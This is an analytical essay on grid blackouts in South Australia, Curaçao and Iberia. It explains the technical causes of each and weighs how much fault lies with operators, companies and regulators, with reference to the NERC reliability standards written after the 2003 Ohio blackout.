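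A short circuit on a line pulls down the voltage over a wide area until relays disconnect the line, which took about a tenth of a second each time. Between 16:16:46 and 16:18:14, five short circuits caused six voltage dips, because one line automatically reconnected while its fault was still there. (These times follow the market's clock, which was half an hour ahead of local time.)

When the voltage at a wind turbine falls below 80 to 90 percent of normal, the turbine's controls switch to a "ride-through" mode, which keeps it connected and helps the voltage recover. The turbines could ride through each of the six dips on its own, but many had a limit on how often they would do so. If ride-through mode started more than a set number of times within two minutes, the turbine disconnected, stopped or reduced its output. The limit protected the mechanical parts from fatigue and allowed time for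 resistors that heat up during a dip to cool.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Times ride-through started | MW at 16:18:08 | MW at 16:18:15.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 226 | 28 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 191 | About 0 |
| Mt Millar | No such limit | 5 | 67 | 2 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 97 | 71 |
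| Canunda and Lake Bonney 1, 2 and 3 | 10 (Lake Bonney 1 unconfirmed) | 0 or 1 | 295 | 280 |

The five farms in the first row began to drop out at 16:18:08.8, and the next three stopped at 16:18:15.1. Mt Millar's turbines cut their output to zero during each dip and were slow to restore it. Together these nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Waterloo went through as many dips as Hornsdale but stayed connected because its limit was higher.

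Power from Victoria immediately replaced the missing output, until the flow on the main link, Heywood, became too great for the two grids to stay synchronized. A protection relay disconnected the link at 16:18:15.8, cutting off about 900 MW. Automatic load shedding was supposed to start when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, but its relays and breakers needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, and the frequency fell too fast. Half a second after the link was disconnected, the frequency dropped below 47 hertz and three of the gas-fired units disconnected. AEMO doubted that the remaining generation could have kept the grid running even if load shedding had worked as designed.

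AEMO also simulated the storm damage without the lasting fall in wind output. South Australia stayed connected to Victoria in the simulation, even when high winds shut down another 200 MW of turbines. If the simulation is right, the settings were necessary for the blackout and the varying wind was not a significant cause.

### What the control rooms knew

AEMO prepared for the storm it expected. At 08:30 it reviewed forecasts of gusts up to 120 km/h, noted that strong winds could make turbines shut down, and began watching the wind farms more closely. At about 09:30 it spoke to ElectraNet, the state's grid company, which had cancelled several maintenance outages but raised no concern about abnormal risks. The grid could have lost 260 MW of generation without losing the Heywood link. When wind output fell sharply at about 15:40, the flow on the link rose to about 160 MW above its secure limit,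 and AEMO's dispatch system brought it back down within 15 minutes.

Nobody had told AEMO about the limit on repeated dips. Before a wind farm connects to the grid, AEMO simulates its behaviour with a computer model that the owner supplies. None of the affected farms' models included the limit. AEMO also generally simulated the most severe faults, those with the lowest voltage or the longest duration, and these simulations would not show what a turbine does after several milder faults. Engineers rarely test a finished wind farm by causing short circuits on a working grid, so AEMO relied on records of farms during real faults, and nobody had reported a problem with repeated dips.

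The N-1 rule also did not reveal the risk, because it covers only one failure at a time, and the turbines' response to a third dip depended on the two before it. The voltage recovered after each early dip and the wind farms kept producing, so the operators' screens would not have shown that some farms had used up their allowance of dips.

A list of the settings would not have helped the operators once the dips began. Most of the turbines with the lowest limit had only nine seconds between their second dip and their third. The Heywood link disconnected seven seconds after those turbines dropped out. Output was changing faster than the control system's ordinary measurements could follow.

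If AEMO had known about the settings before the September storm, it could have taken the precautions it took afterwards. On 3 October it began treating the loss of several wind farms at once as an event the grid had to be able to survive, and it restricted their output until the owners raised the limits. Even if it had known, AEMO might have thought several deep voltage dips within two minutes too unlikely to justify the cost.

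### Whether AEMO should have asked

AEMO arguably should have asked the owners for the information instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. It was responsible for the security of the grid, and its engineers reviewed each wind farm before it connected. At least in hindsight, how many voltage dips a turbine can withstand is a fairly obvious question, because storms often cause several faults in quick succession. As many as 11 had occurred on ElectraNet's network within half an hour.

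There were also earlier warnings about generators' controls. In a statement that the state treasurer read to parliament in March 2017, Dr Marxsen, the head of AEMO, discussed disturbances in 2003 and 2004 that involved coal and gas generators. He said the common element was generators' failure to ride through disturbances "because of complex software control systems" (Parliament of South Australia, 2017). If AEMO had understood this before 2016, it had good reason to ask what else in a generator's software could disconnect it. But Marxsen said this after the blackout, when the pattern was much easier to see.

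In AEMO's defence, it had asked in a general way by requiring each owner to supply an accurate model. An owner or manufacturer could look up the limit, but AEMO would first have had to suspect that one existed, and it knew of no reported case anywhere in the world. Asking directly doesn't guarantee an answer either. When AEMO asked about the settings after the blackout, most companies supplied them, but by March 2017 two had not replied and a third company said it could not provide them.

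The defence is convincing about this setting, but less so about AEMO's general method. AEMO relied on models it had little means of checking for behaviour nobody had yet seen, and a standard question about any control that could disconnect a generator would have taken little effort. That criticism applies to the engineers and managers who approved connections years earlier. The operators on shift had no reason to doubt the models and no way to inspect a turbine's software. E.ON's operators in 2006 had a weaker defence, because RWE had told them its limit by telephone that evening.

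### The compliance findings and the penalties

The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) assessed the conduct of AEMO and the companies against 50 rules. It found a high level of compliance and no breach of AEMO's core obligations to run the market and keep the grid secure. But according to the AER's *Fact sheet* on the findings, AEMO failed to comply with five clauses in the period before the blackout and during the market suspension that followed. Among other failures, it did not take all reasonable steps to keep itself informed of abnormal conditions.

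That clause covers threats such as severe weather, so the finding doesn't establish that AEMO should have discovered the turbine settings. AEMO's own account does show a weakness in how it followed the weather. It did not revisit its 08:30 assessment, even though forecasts from 12:57 included gusts of up to 140 kilometres an hour. AEMO later concluded that a review would have changed nothing under its existing practices. This is plausible, since no forecast mentioned tornadoes and ElectraNet did not think the risk to its lines had increased.

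AEMO said in its *AER investigation report into South Australia's 2016 state-wide blackout* (2018) that it could have done nothing operationally to prevent the event, and that the regulator's report confirmed this. That is fair about the afternoon of the blackout but too generous about the preceding years. The output restrictions AEMO introduced in October were an operational measure, and it lacked only the information to introduce them sooner.

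The wind farm companies also defended their conduct. AGL, which ran some of the affected farms, said in March 2017 that its farms had performed in line with their design, the performance standards and their licences, and that all its active turbines had ridden through at least three faults. AEMO's report gave this some support, noting that the standards contained no specific minimum requirement that would have prevented the lasting loss of output. But a company could still have told AEMO how its turbines would behave.

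The AER separately investigated the moments just before the blackout, and some of the issues went to court, according to the AER's *Fact sheet* on its recommendations. The Federal Court imposed penalties on the wind farm companies responsible for the automatic equipment, rather than on the control room staff who had to deal with what it did.

This was a sensible place to look, because the companies could find out the limits from the turbine manufacturers and were able to change them soon after the blackout. Some farms with a limit of two dips in two minutes raised it to six, and others to at least 15. Farms with a limit of five raised it to 20. The owners told AEMO that they could raise the limits to some extent without damaging the turbines or shortening their lives, so the original settings had been more cautious than the equipment required.

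The change was tested on 3 March 2017, when three severe faults hit the South Australian grid within two seconds. All the running farms from the first row of the table stayed connected. AEMO thought some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected with the old settings. Spain had a similar problem in 2025, when some of the renewable plants that disconnected automatically had overvoltage protection set below regulatory limits, according to pv magazine.

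### Curaçao: one command that changed two things

Unlike in South Australia, an operator's command contributed to the blackout on Curaçao. The whole island lost power at 2:51 a.m. on 27 August 2025, and the utility, Aqualectra, reconnected the last customers at 1:08 a.m. the next day, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Aqualectra Explains Cause of Island-Wide Blackout and Outlines Next Steps* (2025).

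On the day of the blackout, Curaçao Chronicle's *Massive Blackout in Curaçao Triggered by Power Plant Failures* (2025) reported that two power plants at Dokweg had shut down, and Aqualectra also pointed to a sudden drop in wind. By October the company described the drop in wind as a trigger but not the root cause. Its chief technical officer, Rudolf Garmes, told parliament that 25 separate incidents had occurred within half an hour, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Aqualectra Clarifies Cause of August Power Blackout* (2025).

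An independent review by the engineering consultancy ENGIE/Laborelec for the island's regulator, the RAC, clarified the operator's part. Curaçao Chronicle's *Report Reveals Chain of Events Behind Curaçao’s August 2025 Blackout* summarised the review in August 2026. After a large change in wind output, generating units at Dokweg increased their output in response to the changing frequency. One of them reached its temperature limit and automatically reduced its output. This happened five times in a row.

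The unit was in "droop" mode, in which a generator raises its output when the frequency falls and lowers it when the frequency rises. An overheating unit in this mode can get stuck in a cycle, because low frequency keeps triggering increases in output that the unit cannot sustain. The operator switched it to a mode that held its active power (the part that does useful work) constant, which was a reasonable way to break the cycle. The reviewers called the intervention understandable.

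But the same command also switched the unit to a constant power factor, which fixes the ratio between active and reactive power. For example, a hypothetical unit producing 10 MW at a power factor of 0.95 exchanges about 3.3 megavars of reactive power with the grid, whatever the voltage. A unit that controls voltage supplies more reactive power when the voltage falls and less when it rises. The Dokweg unit stopped doing this after the switch, and its unsuitable reactive power setting worsened the island's reactive power balance.

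### Why a competent operator could miss the side effect

Operators learn to treat frequency and voltage as largely separate problems, and generators usually have separate controls for each. An operator who knows this well has good reason to expect that a command about active power won't affect voltage control. A novice without that expectation might be more inclined to look the command up. An operator can't tell from general engineering knowledge that a manufacturer or utility has linked two functions in a particular machine's control logic.

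The result of the command could also have misled the operator, who wanted to stop the unit from repeatedly cutting its output. The obvious check was whether the output then held steady, and if it did, the command would have seemed to work. The harm would have appeared in the voltage, which other generators and the rest of the grid also affect, while much else was going wrong. An operator who saw the voltage move might not have connected it with a command about active power.

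The reviewers identified the unclear procedure for changing modes and the engines' control logic as major contributors to the blackout. Aqualectra has since rewritten the procedure, put it where operators at Dokweg can see it, and changed the control logic for switching modes. Changing the logic is probably the more dependable remedy, because it doesn't require operators to remember a warning. The reviewers also thought that the battery system Aqualectra was installing would "very likely" have prevented the blackout if it had been in full service. By steadying the frequency, the battery might have kept the unit from overheating, so that the operator had no need to intervene.

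Curaçao Chronicle's *RAC Says 2025 Island-Wide Blackout Was Separate From Earlier Technical Deficiencies* (2026) reports that the RAC described the blackout as an unfortunate sequence of technical events, separate from the shortcomings found after earlier blackouts. The timing of the wind may have been bad luck, but Aqualectra could have corrected the unclear procedure beforehand. The reviewers still considered formal procedures a weakness in 2026. Curaçao Chronicle's *Independent Review Finds Aqualectra Has Made Major Progress* reports that they saw a small number of very knowledgeable employees covering a wide range of technical work. In such an organisation, a few people may know about a side effect like this one without anyone adding it to the written instructions, and an operator on a night shift can't count on one of them being there.

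Aqualectra's staff were surprised again when they tried to restore the grid. Backup power at Dokweg that was supposed to last about eight hours ran out in less than one, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Seven Failed Attempts to Restore Power Expose Weaknesses After 2025 Curaçao Blackout*. They restored the grid only on the eighth attempt.

The operator's command helped cause the blackout, unlike anything AEMO's operators did, but that alone is not evidence of personal fault. If the unit's controls clearly displayed the new voltage mode and the operator had time to read them, the operator missed a check that a careful colleague might have made. Even then, the lapse would be small, because the operator had a sound reason for the command and the procedure was unclear.

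## Spain and Portugal 2025: a collapse too fast for manual control

The operator on Curaçao had good reason to think that a command about active power would not affect the voltage. On 28 April 2025, by contrast, operators at Spain's grid company, Red Eléctrica, took steps that engineers know can raise the voltage, because they had a more urgent problem. The steps solved that problem, and the voltage stayed within its limits for another ten minutes. It then rose too fast for anyone in a control room to stop it, and at 12:33 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

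More than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's expert panel described it as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. In New York and Ohio, disconnecting customers in time could have saved the grid, but when the voltage is too high, doing so can make the problem worse.

### How the voltage gets too high

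A live high-voltage line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power, which pushes the voltage up. It also absorbs reactive power, in an amount that grows with the square of the current.

Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and absorbs 100 at its present current, so it removes a net 40 megavars from the grid. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each line carries half the current and absorbs 25 megavars. Together the two lines produce 120 megavars and absorb 50, adding a net 70 to the grid. The same power reaches the same customers, but other equipment has to absorb 110 megavars more, or the voltage will rise.

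Some of that equipment is simple, such as the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power while it is connected. Spain's operators connected and disconnected theirs manually. The generators in large conventional power stations can automatically absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Engineers call them synchronous generators because they spin in step with the grid's frequency.

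Wind and solar plants can also respond to the voltage if their controls allow it, but Spanish regulations required them to run at a fixed power factor, as the unit on Curaçao did after its operator changed its mode. A plant that absorbs reactive power in this mode absorbs less whenever its output falls, even if the voltage is already high. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a power factor of 0.98, a 500 MW fall in output removes about 100 megavars of absorption.

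### Two oscillations and the steps against them

That Monday was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. The voltage had become more variable since about nine in the morning but was mostly within its limits. At 12:03 power and voltage across the peninsula began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to unstable converters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar plants to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. The swing died out by 12:08. A slower swing, of a kind grid companies know well, followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which large areas of the continental grid moved against each other about once every five seconds.

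Operators had to respond to the swings because a growing oscillation can disconnect lines and generators. They reduced exports to France, reconnected 11 lines inside Spain, and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. Reconnecting lines strengthens the connections between parts of a grid. Damping measures how quickly a swing dies away, and at zero the swing would continue indefinitely. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that the damping of the first oscillation rose from near zero to about 6 percent, and that of the second to about 4 percent. The French and Spanish grid companies had already agreed on these measures in a common protocol.

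But the extra lines produced reactive power, and with lower exports the lines carried less current and absorbed less of it. Operators had also disconnected some reactors to support the voltage when it dropped during the oscillations. They reconnected reactors as the voltage recovered, and by 12:32 about 58 percent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was in service.

By then the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts (kV), the top of the normal European range for a 400 kV grid. The oscillations had met no criterion on the European scale for classifying grid incidents, according to the part of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). An operator at 12:31 could reasonably have thought the worst was over.

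### From 12:32 to the collapse

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces |
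| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding started |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, failed |

The large plants probably cut their output because market schedules changed. Some had no limit on how quickly they could change output, and the panel found that the fastest changes affected the voltage about as abruptly as switching grid equipment. Rooftop solar panels also began to disconnect as the voltage rose, which accounted for part of a 317 MW increase in the power that local networks drew from the main grid.

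The first large disconnection happened at a voltage that looked harmless from the control room. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. The panel found that relays at several plants were responding to a higher voltage on the plant's own side of the transformer, which grid operators generally do not monitor. The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When that absorption stopped, the voltage rose further at neighbouring plants, and their relays disconnected them too.

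Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, and the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, as in New York in 1977.

The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. A rough calculation supports this. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) uses a computer model of such cascades and assumes that a manually switched reactor takes effect after 30 seconds. If an operator had ordered one at the moment the Granada transformer disconnected, it would have begun absorbing reactive power at 12:33:27, three seconds after the last link to France failed. The relays in the model wait a second at most. An operator who reacted as soon as the voltage began to rise at 12:32:00 would have had a better chance, but only by recognising within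 seconds that this rise was different from the morning's earlier ones.

### What was in the operators' hands

Most of the conditions for the cascade existed before anyone came on shift.

| What raised the voltage or left it uncontrolled | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor | Spanish regulators |
| The 400 kV grid could at times run at up to 435 kV | Spanish regulators |
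| Relays at some plants acted too early or without a delay | Plant owners |
| Some conventional generators absorbed too little reactive power | Plant owners, under a rule with no penalty |
| Reactors needed manual switching | Red Eléctrica |
| Few large generators able to control voltage were running | The market and Red Eléctrica's daily schedule |
| Exports fell and 11 lines came back into service | Operators, under a protocol agreed with France |
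| About 42 percent of reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32 | Operators |

Spain's voltage rules left little margin. Elsewhere in Europe the normal limit was 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Spanish power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its limits at a voltage that entitled some plants to disconnect.

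The first of the two decisions in the table that operators made themselves is easy to defend, because they faced a real danger, followed the agreed procedure and ended both oscillations. The second, leaving reactors unused, is more serious. Operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. With more reactors already in service, the voltage would have been lower when the final rise began at 12:32.

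But the voltage was then within its limits, and it had dropped twice in the previous half hour. Connecting every reactor would have risked low voltage if the oscillations had returned. Albustami and colleagues write that control rooms have no tool for calculating how large a reserve they need, and that ordinary contingency analysis doesn't include plants' relay settings. Red Eléctrica also couldn't see in real time how far the generators' reactive power fell short of what the rules required.

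A better warning tool might have helped. Albustami and Taha built one and tried it on a simulated network that collapses in much the same way as Spain's did. It flagged the fall in renewable output as dangerous beforehand, along with 45 of the 73 other events they tested. An operator who saw so many warnings would have known that the grid was fragile, but not which event to guard against. The tool also needs voltage data from inside each plant. When it had only measurements from the transmission side, roughly what a Spanish operator had, it could not assess 98 percent of the plants on four other test networks.

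Telephone recordings would help settle whether anyone considered connecting more reactors after 12:22. The tapes from New York and Ohio showed what operators believed at particular moments, which matters greatly in judging personal fault. ENTSO-E's briefing on the final report covers the switching but not the conversations. Recordings would add little about the last 38 seconds, when nothing an operator said or thought could have changed the outcome. Judging by the switching and the measurements, the operators bear at most a small share of the fault.

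### Reserves, automatic control and missing records

The panel's recommendations would mostly take the last-minute work away from operators. It wanted generators, wherever possible, to respond to the voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor. It recommended that grid companies hold enough reactive reserve, monitor it in real time, and check that plants' relay settings suit the grid, and that Spain keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV. It also called for smoother changes in plants' output, more high-resolution monitors to detect oscillations, and routine checks whenever a plant disconnects unexpectedly on an ordinary day. Such checks might have found the badly set relays one at a time.

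Accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommended automatic control of reactors. Power Magazine reports that the panel said grid companies should install it. Enlit World, a trade publication, reports a weaker recommendation that they should analyse the approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. All the recommendations are voluntary.

Simulations by Albustami and colleagues support the case for automation. Across 108 events in four test networks, plants disconnected 1,363 times without intervention. Fast automatic actions prevented all of these disconnections within the two seconds simulated, and the most effective action was changing how much reactive power each plant absorbed. That result depended on relays that reset as soon as the voltage fell back below their threshold. A relay that resets only 2 percent lower, or a small error in the voltage it measures,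 could greatly change the reserve needed. Somebody would therefore have to choose the settings for automatic voltage control correctly and disclose them, as the wind farms' undisclosed settings in South Australia had shown.

Missing data limited the panel's work. France and Portugal supplied their data on time, but the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several local network companies and generating companies in Spain, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Some owners told the panel they kept no fault records, according to pv magazine. The local network companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, so the panel relied on figures that two solar equipment manufacturers volunteered. There were also too few high-resolution monitors to reconstruct the oscillations fully, according to Digital Substation, an industry publication.

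José Luis Domínguez-García, an engineer at the Catalan energy research institute IREC, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* that the panel had used a realistic model where data did not exist or companies had not shared it. He thought the conclusions had a strong foundation. He is probably right about the general mechanism, which measurements on the main grid show well. The missing data matters more for deciding who was at fault. An investigator needs a plant's records to prove that it disconnected too early, and those records belong to an owner who may face a penalty.

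### A restoration that nobody had fully rehearsed

Restoring the grid raised separate questions about Red Eléctrica's preparation. Some power stations can start without outside power, and operators use them to build small live areas that they then join together. Several attempts to do this failed in Spain, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems failed at generating companies and local network companies, though not at the grid companies. Portugal had its grid back at 00:22 the next day, and Spain at about 04:00.

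The CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one local network company to assess the recovery. In its report of 30 September 2026, it called the recovery "swift and effective", according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. But it also found that nobody had ever tested the whole process, and that some stations in the contingency plans were unavailable when operators needed them. Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026) adds that the regulator found some of the plans out of date.

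The CNMC wanted Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely and keep their planned outages from coinciding. This criticism concerns coordination in the months and years before the blackout. Operators on shift that afternoon had to improvise around stations they had reason to think were ready. In line with the regulator's complaint about testing, the panel advised making realistic restart tests compulsory every three years.

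### The dispute over blame

In its own June report, Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed the power stations. It said that some had disconnected while the voltage was still within the range where the rules required them to stay connected, and that conventional generators had not absorbed the reactive power they were supposed to. It said its daily calculation of which generators to run was correct, "always assuming" that all of them met their obligations.

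The panel's findings support much of this. Many relay settings diverged from the requirements or from what the grid needed. Some conventional generators also fell short of the rule on reactive power, and the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* suggests that this shortfall was perhaps critical. The rule, which is easy to misread, required a generator to match its reference value at least 75 percent of the time. pv magazine instead reported that generators had supplied less than 75 percent of the required output at critical moments, which is a more damaging claim. A generator could break the actual rule over many hours and still perform well in the crucial minute, or comply overall and fail in that minute.

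Red Eléctrica's defence is weakest where it assumes that every generator complied with the rule. The rule carried no financial penalty and did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and Red Eléctrica had no live check on compliance. Red Eléctrica also attributed both oscillations to possible faults inside a power plant. The panel agreed that converters had driven the first, but classed the second as a natural swing of the European grid.

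The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation and had ignored repeated warnings of a structural weakness in voltage control (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). The American research institute EPRI partly supports the first point, noting that the number of large generators online that could control voltage was the lowest in recent years. But scheduling too few generators does not excuse those that were running and absorbed too little reactive power. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests, because a grid with few such generators depends more heavily on each of them.

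The Spanish government has rejected claims that the country's reliance on renewable energy exposed the grid to a blackout (Euronews, 2026). Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, likewise said that the problem was voltage control, whatever the type of generation. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's. This evidence is a good answer to people who blame solar power as such, but it answers criticism of the state less well, because regulations kept the renewable plants at a fixed power factor. According to Sanchez Molina in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, the panel's factual report of October 2025 broadly matched the government's earlier account.

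### The CNMC's cases

The CNMC has opened proceedings against companies on both sides of the dispute, including Red Eléctrica, Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy. Possible fines of €558 million were still pending when the term of the regulator's president, Cani Fernández, ended in June 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last.

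On 3 December 2026, Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC had set amounts for its first proposed penalties, all for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists three cases that the regulator opened as "very serious", against Iberdrola, Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, and a company it calls ANAT. It also reports that the CNMC may reduce some serious charges to minor ones, so the number of open cases is a poor guide to how much fault the regulator will find.

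The CNMC has some stake in the matter it is judging. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists three CNMC staff and one Red Eléctrica employee as members of ENTSO-E's panel. The regulator had also confirmed that the grid could sometimes reach 435 kV, a limit the panel now wants Spain to abandon. Its findings against the companies may still be right, but it has less reason than an outsider to scrutinise the rules those companies were following.

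The cases described in these reports are all against companies. Neither ENTSO-E's briefing nor Red Eléctrica's summary of its own report names an operator or blames the people on shift. A finding against one of its own operators would weaken Red Eléctrica's defence, which is that the control room acted correctly and the power stations did not.

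## Rules written after the blackouts and whom they bind

ENTSO-E's expert panel could only recommend changes after the Iberian blackout. North America's reliability standards were voluntary too when the alarms failed in Ohio in 2003. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists contact with trees, poor emergency training and operators' inability to visualise events among the factors that the 2003 blackout shared with earlier failures, including those of 1965 and 1996. The Task Force concluded that some companies had never properly acted on the lessons of earlier blackouts, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

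The US Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC writes and enforces the standards, and FERC has to approve them for the United States. Canadian provinces adopt them separately, sometimes much later.

### What became of the 2004 recommendations

The Task Force made 46 recommendations. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Energy published the Task Force's report on progress in carrying them out. Some findings about equipment had led to action fairly quickly. NERC had adopted a standard on trees near power lines, and its engineers had reviewed the backup relay settings at almost 11,000 line ends. The recommendations about operators had more mixed results.

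The Task Force had wanted legislators and regulators to protect from lawsuits anyone who shed load under approved guidelines, and to affirm publicly that doing so was not a sign of operator failure. It thought operators and companies might otherwise hesitate when they needed to act.

The 2006 report mentions no new law to protect operators from liability for shedding load. Some American state regulators had said informally that existing protection was adequate, and the Canadian authorities reported the same. FERC was willing to consider companies' requests to limit their liability in their terms for carrying power. NERC had adopted standards on when to shed load manually, and the report concluded that operators who followed them "are presumed to have adequate protection against liability claims".

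A presumption is weaker than the legal shield the Task Force had asked for, and it covers only lawsuits. After the 1977 blackout, Food Pageant, the grocery chain that proved gross negligence, sued Con Edison and not its operator. An operator who blacks out part of a city probably has more to fear from their employer than from a lawsuit. The 2006 report warned that retaliation could be a strong deterrent and called for "constant vigilance", but it described no measure against retaliation.

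A narrower recommendation covered computer support staff at FirstEnergy and MISO, who had left operators without working tools. The Task Force wanted both organisations to bar these staff from changing how well monitoring tools worked without the operators' knowledge and consent. Both wrote procedures, and NERC checked MISO's. FirstEnergy's procedures covered unplanned failures as well as planned work.

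NERC set the training requirement, with the Task Force's support. From 2004, everyone who ran or monitored the main grid in real time was to have at least five days a year of emergency training and drills with realistic simulations. The drills had to cover the criteria for declaring an emergency, which FirstEnergy had never given its operators. In June 2005, a NERC team watched a simulator exercise at FirstEnergy and was impressed.

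Two less prominent measures may have helped operators more than legal protection would have. NERC ordered FirstEnergy to develop the ability to cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes, which its operators could not have done in 2003. NERC also made MISO check whether its agreements allowed it to give emergency orders, including orders to shed load, and later verified that MISO had the authority it needed.

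NERC found it harder to define when an emergency begins. The Task Force had asked for common definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions. In 2006 the reliability coordinators were only trying some out, because they thought simple terms missed nuances that mattered in deciding what to do. Operators therefore kept much of their discretion over when to declare an emergency.

### A rule about silent alarms

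GE corrected the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software by November 2003 and sent the fix to more than 100 other customers. NERC surveyed control rooms about their tools in 2005, but its board did not adopt a general standard on alarm failures until May 2016. FERC approved it that September, 13 years after the blackout.

Two NERC standards require organisations to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor has failed. *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018) binds reliability coordinators. *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010) binds grid companies and balancing authorities, the organisations that keep generation equal to demand in each area.

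NERC gives each requirement a risk factor, which is medium for this one, and grades each breach by severity. A reliability coordinator commits a "severe" breach if it has no monitor and a "high" one if its monitor fails to notify the operators.

The lower grade covers something that could easily happen. The standard doesn't specify how a monitor should detect a failure, so a company could install one that checks only whether the program is running. Such a monitor would have missed the Ohio failure. But the company would still break the rule as soon as a failure occurred without a warning to its operators, and it would rightly be held responsible.

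IRO-018 also requires reliability coordinators to set criteria for the quality of their data and analysis and to show operators whether the results are good enough. Missing data had disabled MISO's state estimator in 2003. FERC had NERC raise the risk factor for the data requirement from medium to high.

### Authority over tools and over the grid

NERC's standards use the term "System Operator" for the person on shift, because a "Transmission Operator" is a company. *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6), NERC's main standard for running the grid in real time, contains 23 requirements, all binding on organisations. Several address failures like those in earlier blackouts, including blackouts outside North America.

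| Requirement | What a grid company must do | Risk factor | A past failure of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | Obey its balancing authority, unless this is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements | High | Indian states hardly reduced their load when told to (2012) |
| R8 | Tell its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about operations that could cause an emergency | High | E.ON gave its neighbours three hours' notice of a changed plan (2006) |
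| R9 | Tell them about planned outages of its monitoring tools, and unplanned ones of 30 minutes or more | Medium | FirstEnergy never reported that its alarms had failed (2003) |
| R13 | Make sure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes | High | E.ON left its operators to decide when to calculate (2006) |
| R18 | Use the strictest limit where limits differ | High | E.ON worked to a higher limit than RWE on a shared line (2006) |

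R9 depends on the alarm rule. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, so under that rule the alarm failure would have become reportable at about 14:44, roughly 20 minutes before the first major line failed. But the company could have reported it only if someone there had known about it.

Only R16 and R17 mention the people on shift. They require grid companies and balancing authorities to let their operators approve planned outages and maintenance of the control equipment, monitoring tools and communication links they rely on. An earlier version of NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard (IRO-002-5) put the same duty on reliability coordinators. These requirements thus turned what the Task Force had asked of two organisations into a general rule. NERC gives R16 and R17 a high risk factor.

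The general rule is narrower in one respect than what the Task Force wanted. R16 and R17 cover planned outages and maintenance, whereas the Task Force wanted computer staff to get consent before making any change that affected the tools. If a server crashes and a technician restarts it in a hurry, as happened in Ohio, the operators have no clear right to be consulted. Under the alarm rule, they should at least learn if the restart leaves the alarms not working.

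TOP-001-6 is less explicit about who may take emergency action on the grid itself. R1 requires a grid company to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. The standard does not require the company to let the operator on duty shed load without first calling a manager. A company could leave the operator's authority unclear for years and violate R1 only when an emergency came and nobody acted.

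Even an operator with clear authority might hesitate to use it. In 1977 Con Edison's operator was authorised to shed load but still waited for his supervisor. R5 would at least remove one source of doubt today, because a company's reluctance to cut off its own customers is not a permitted reason to disobey an instruction.

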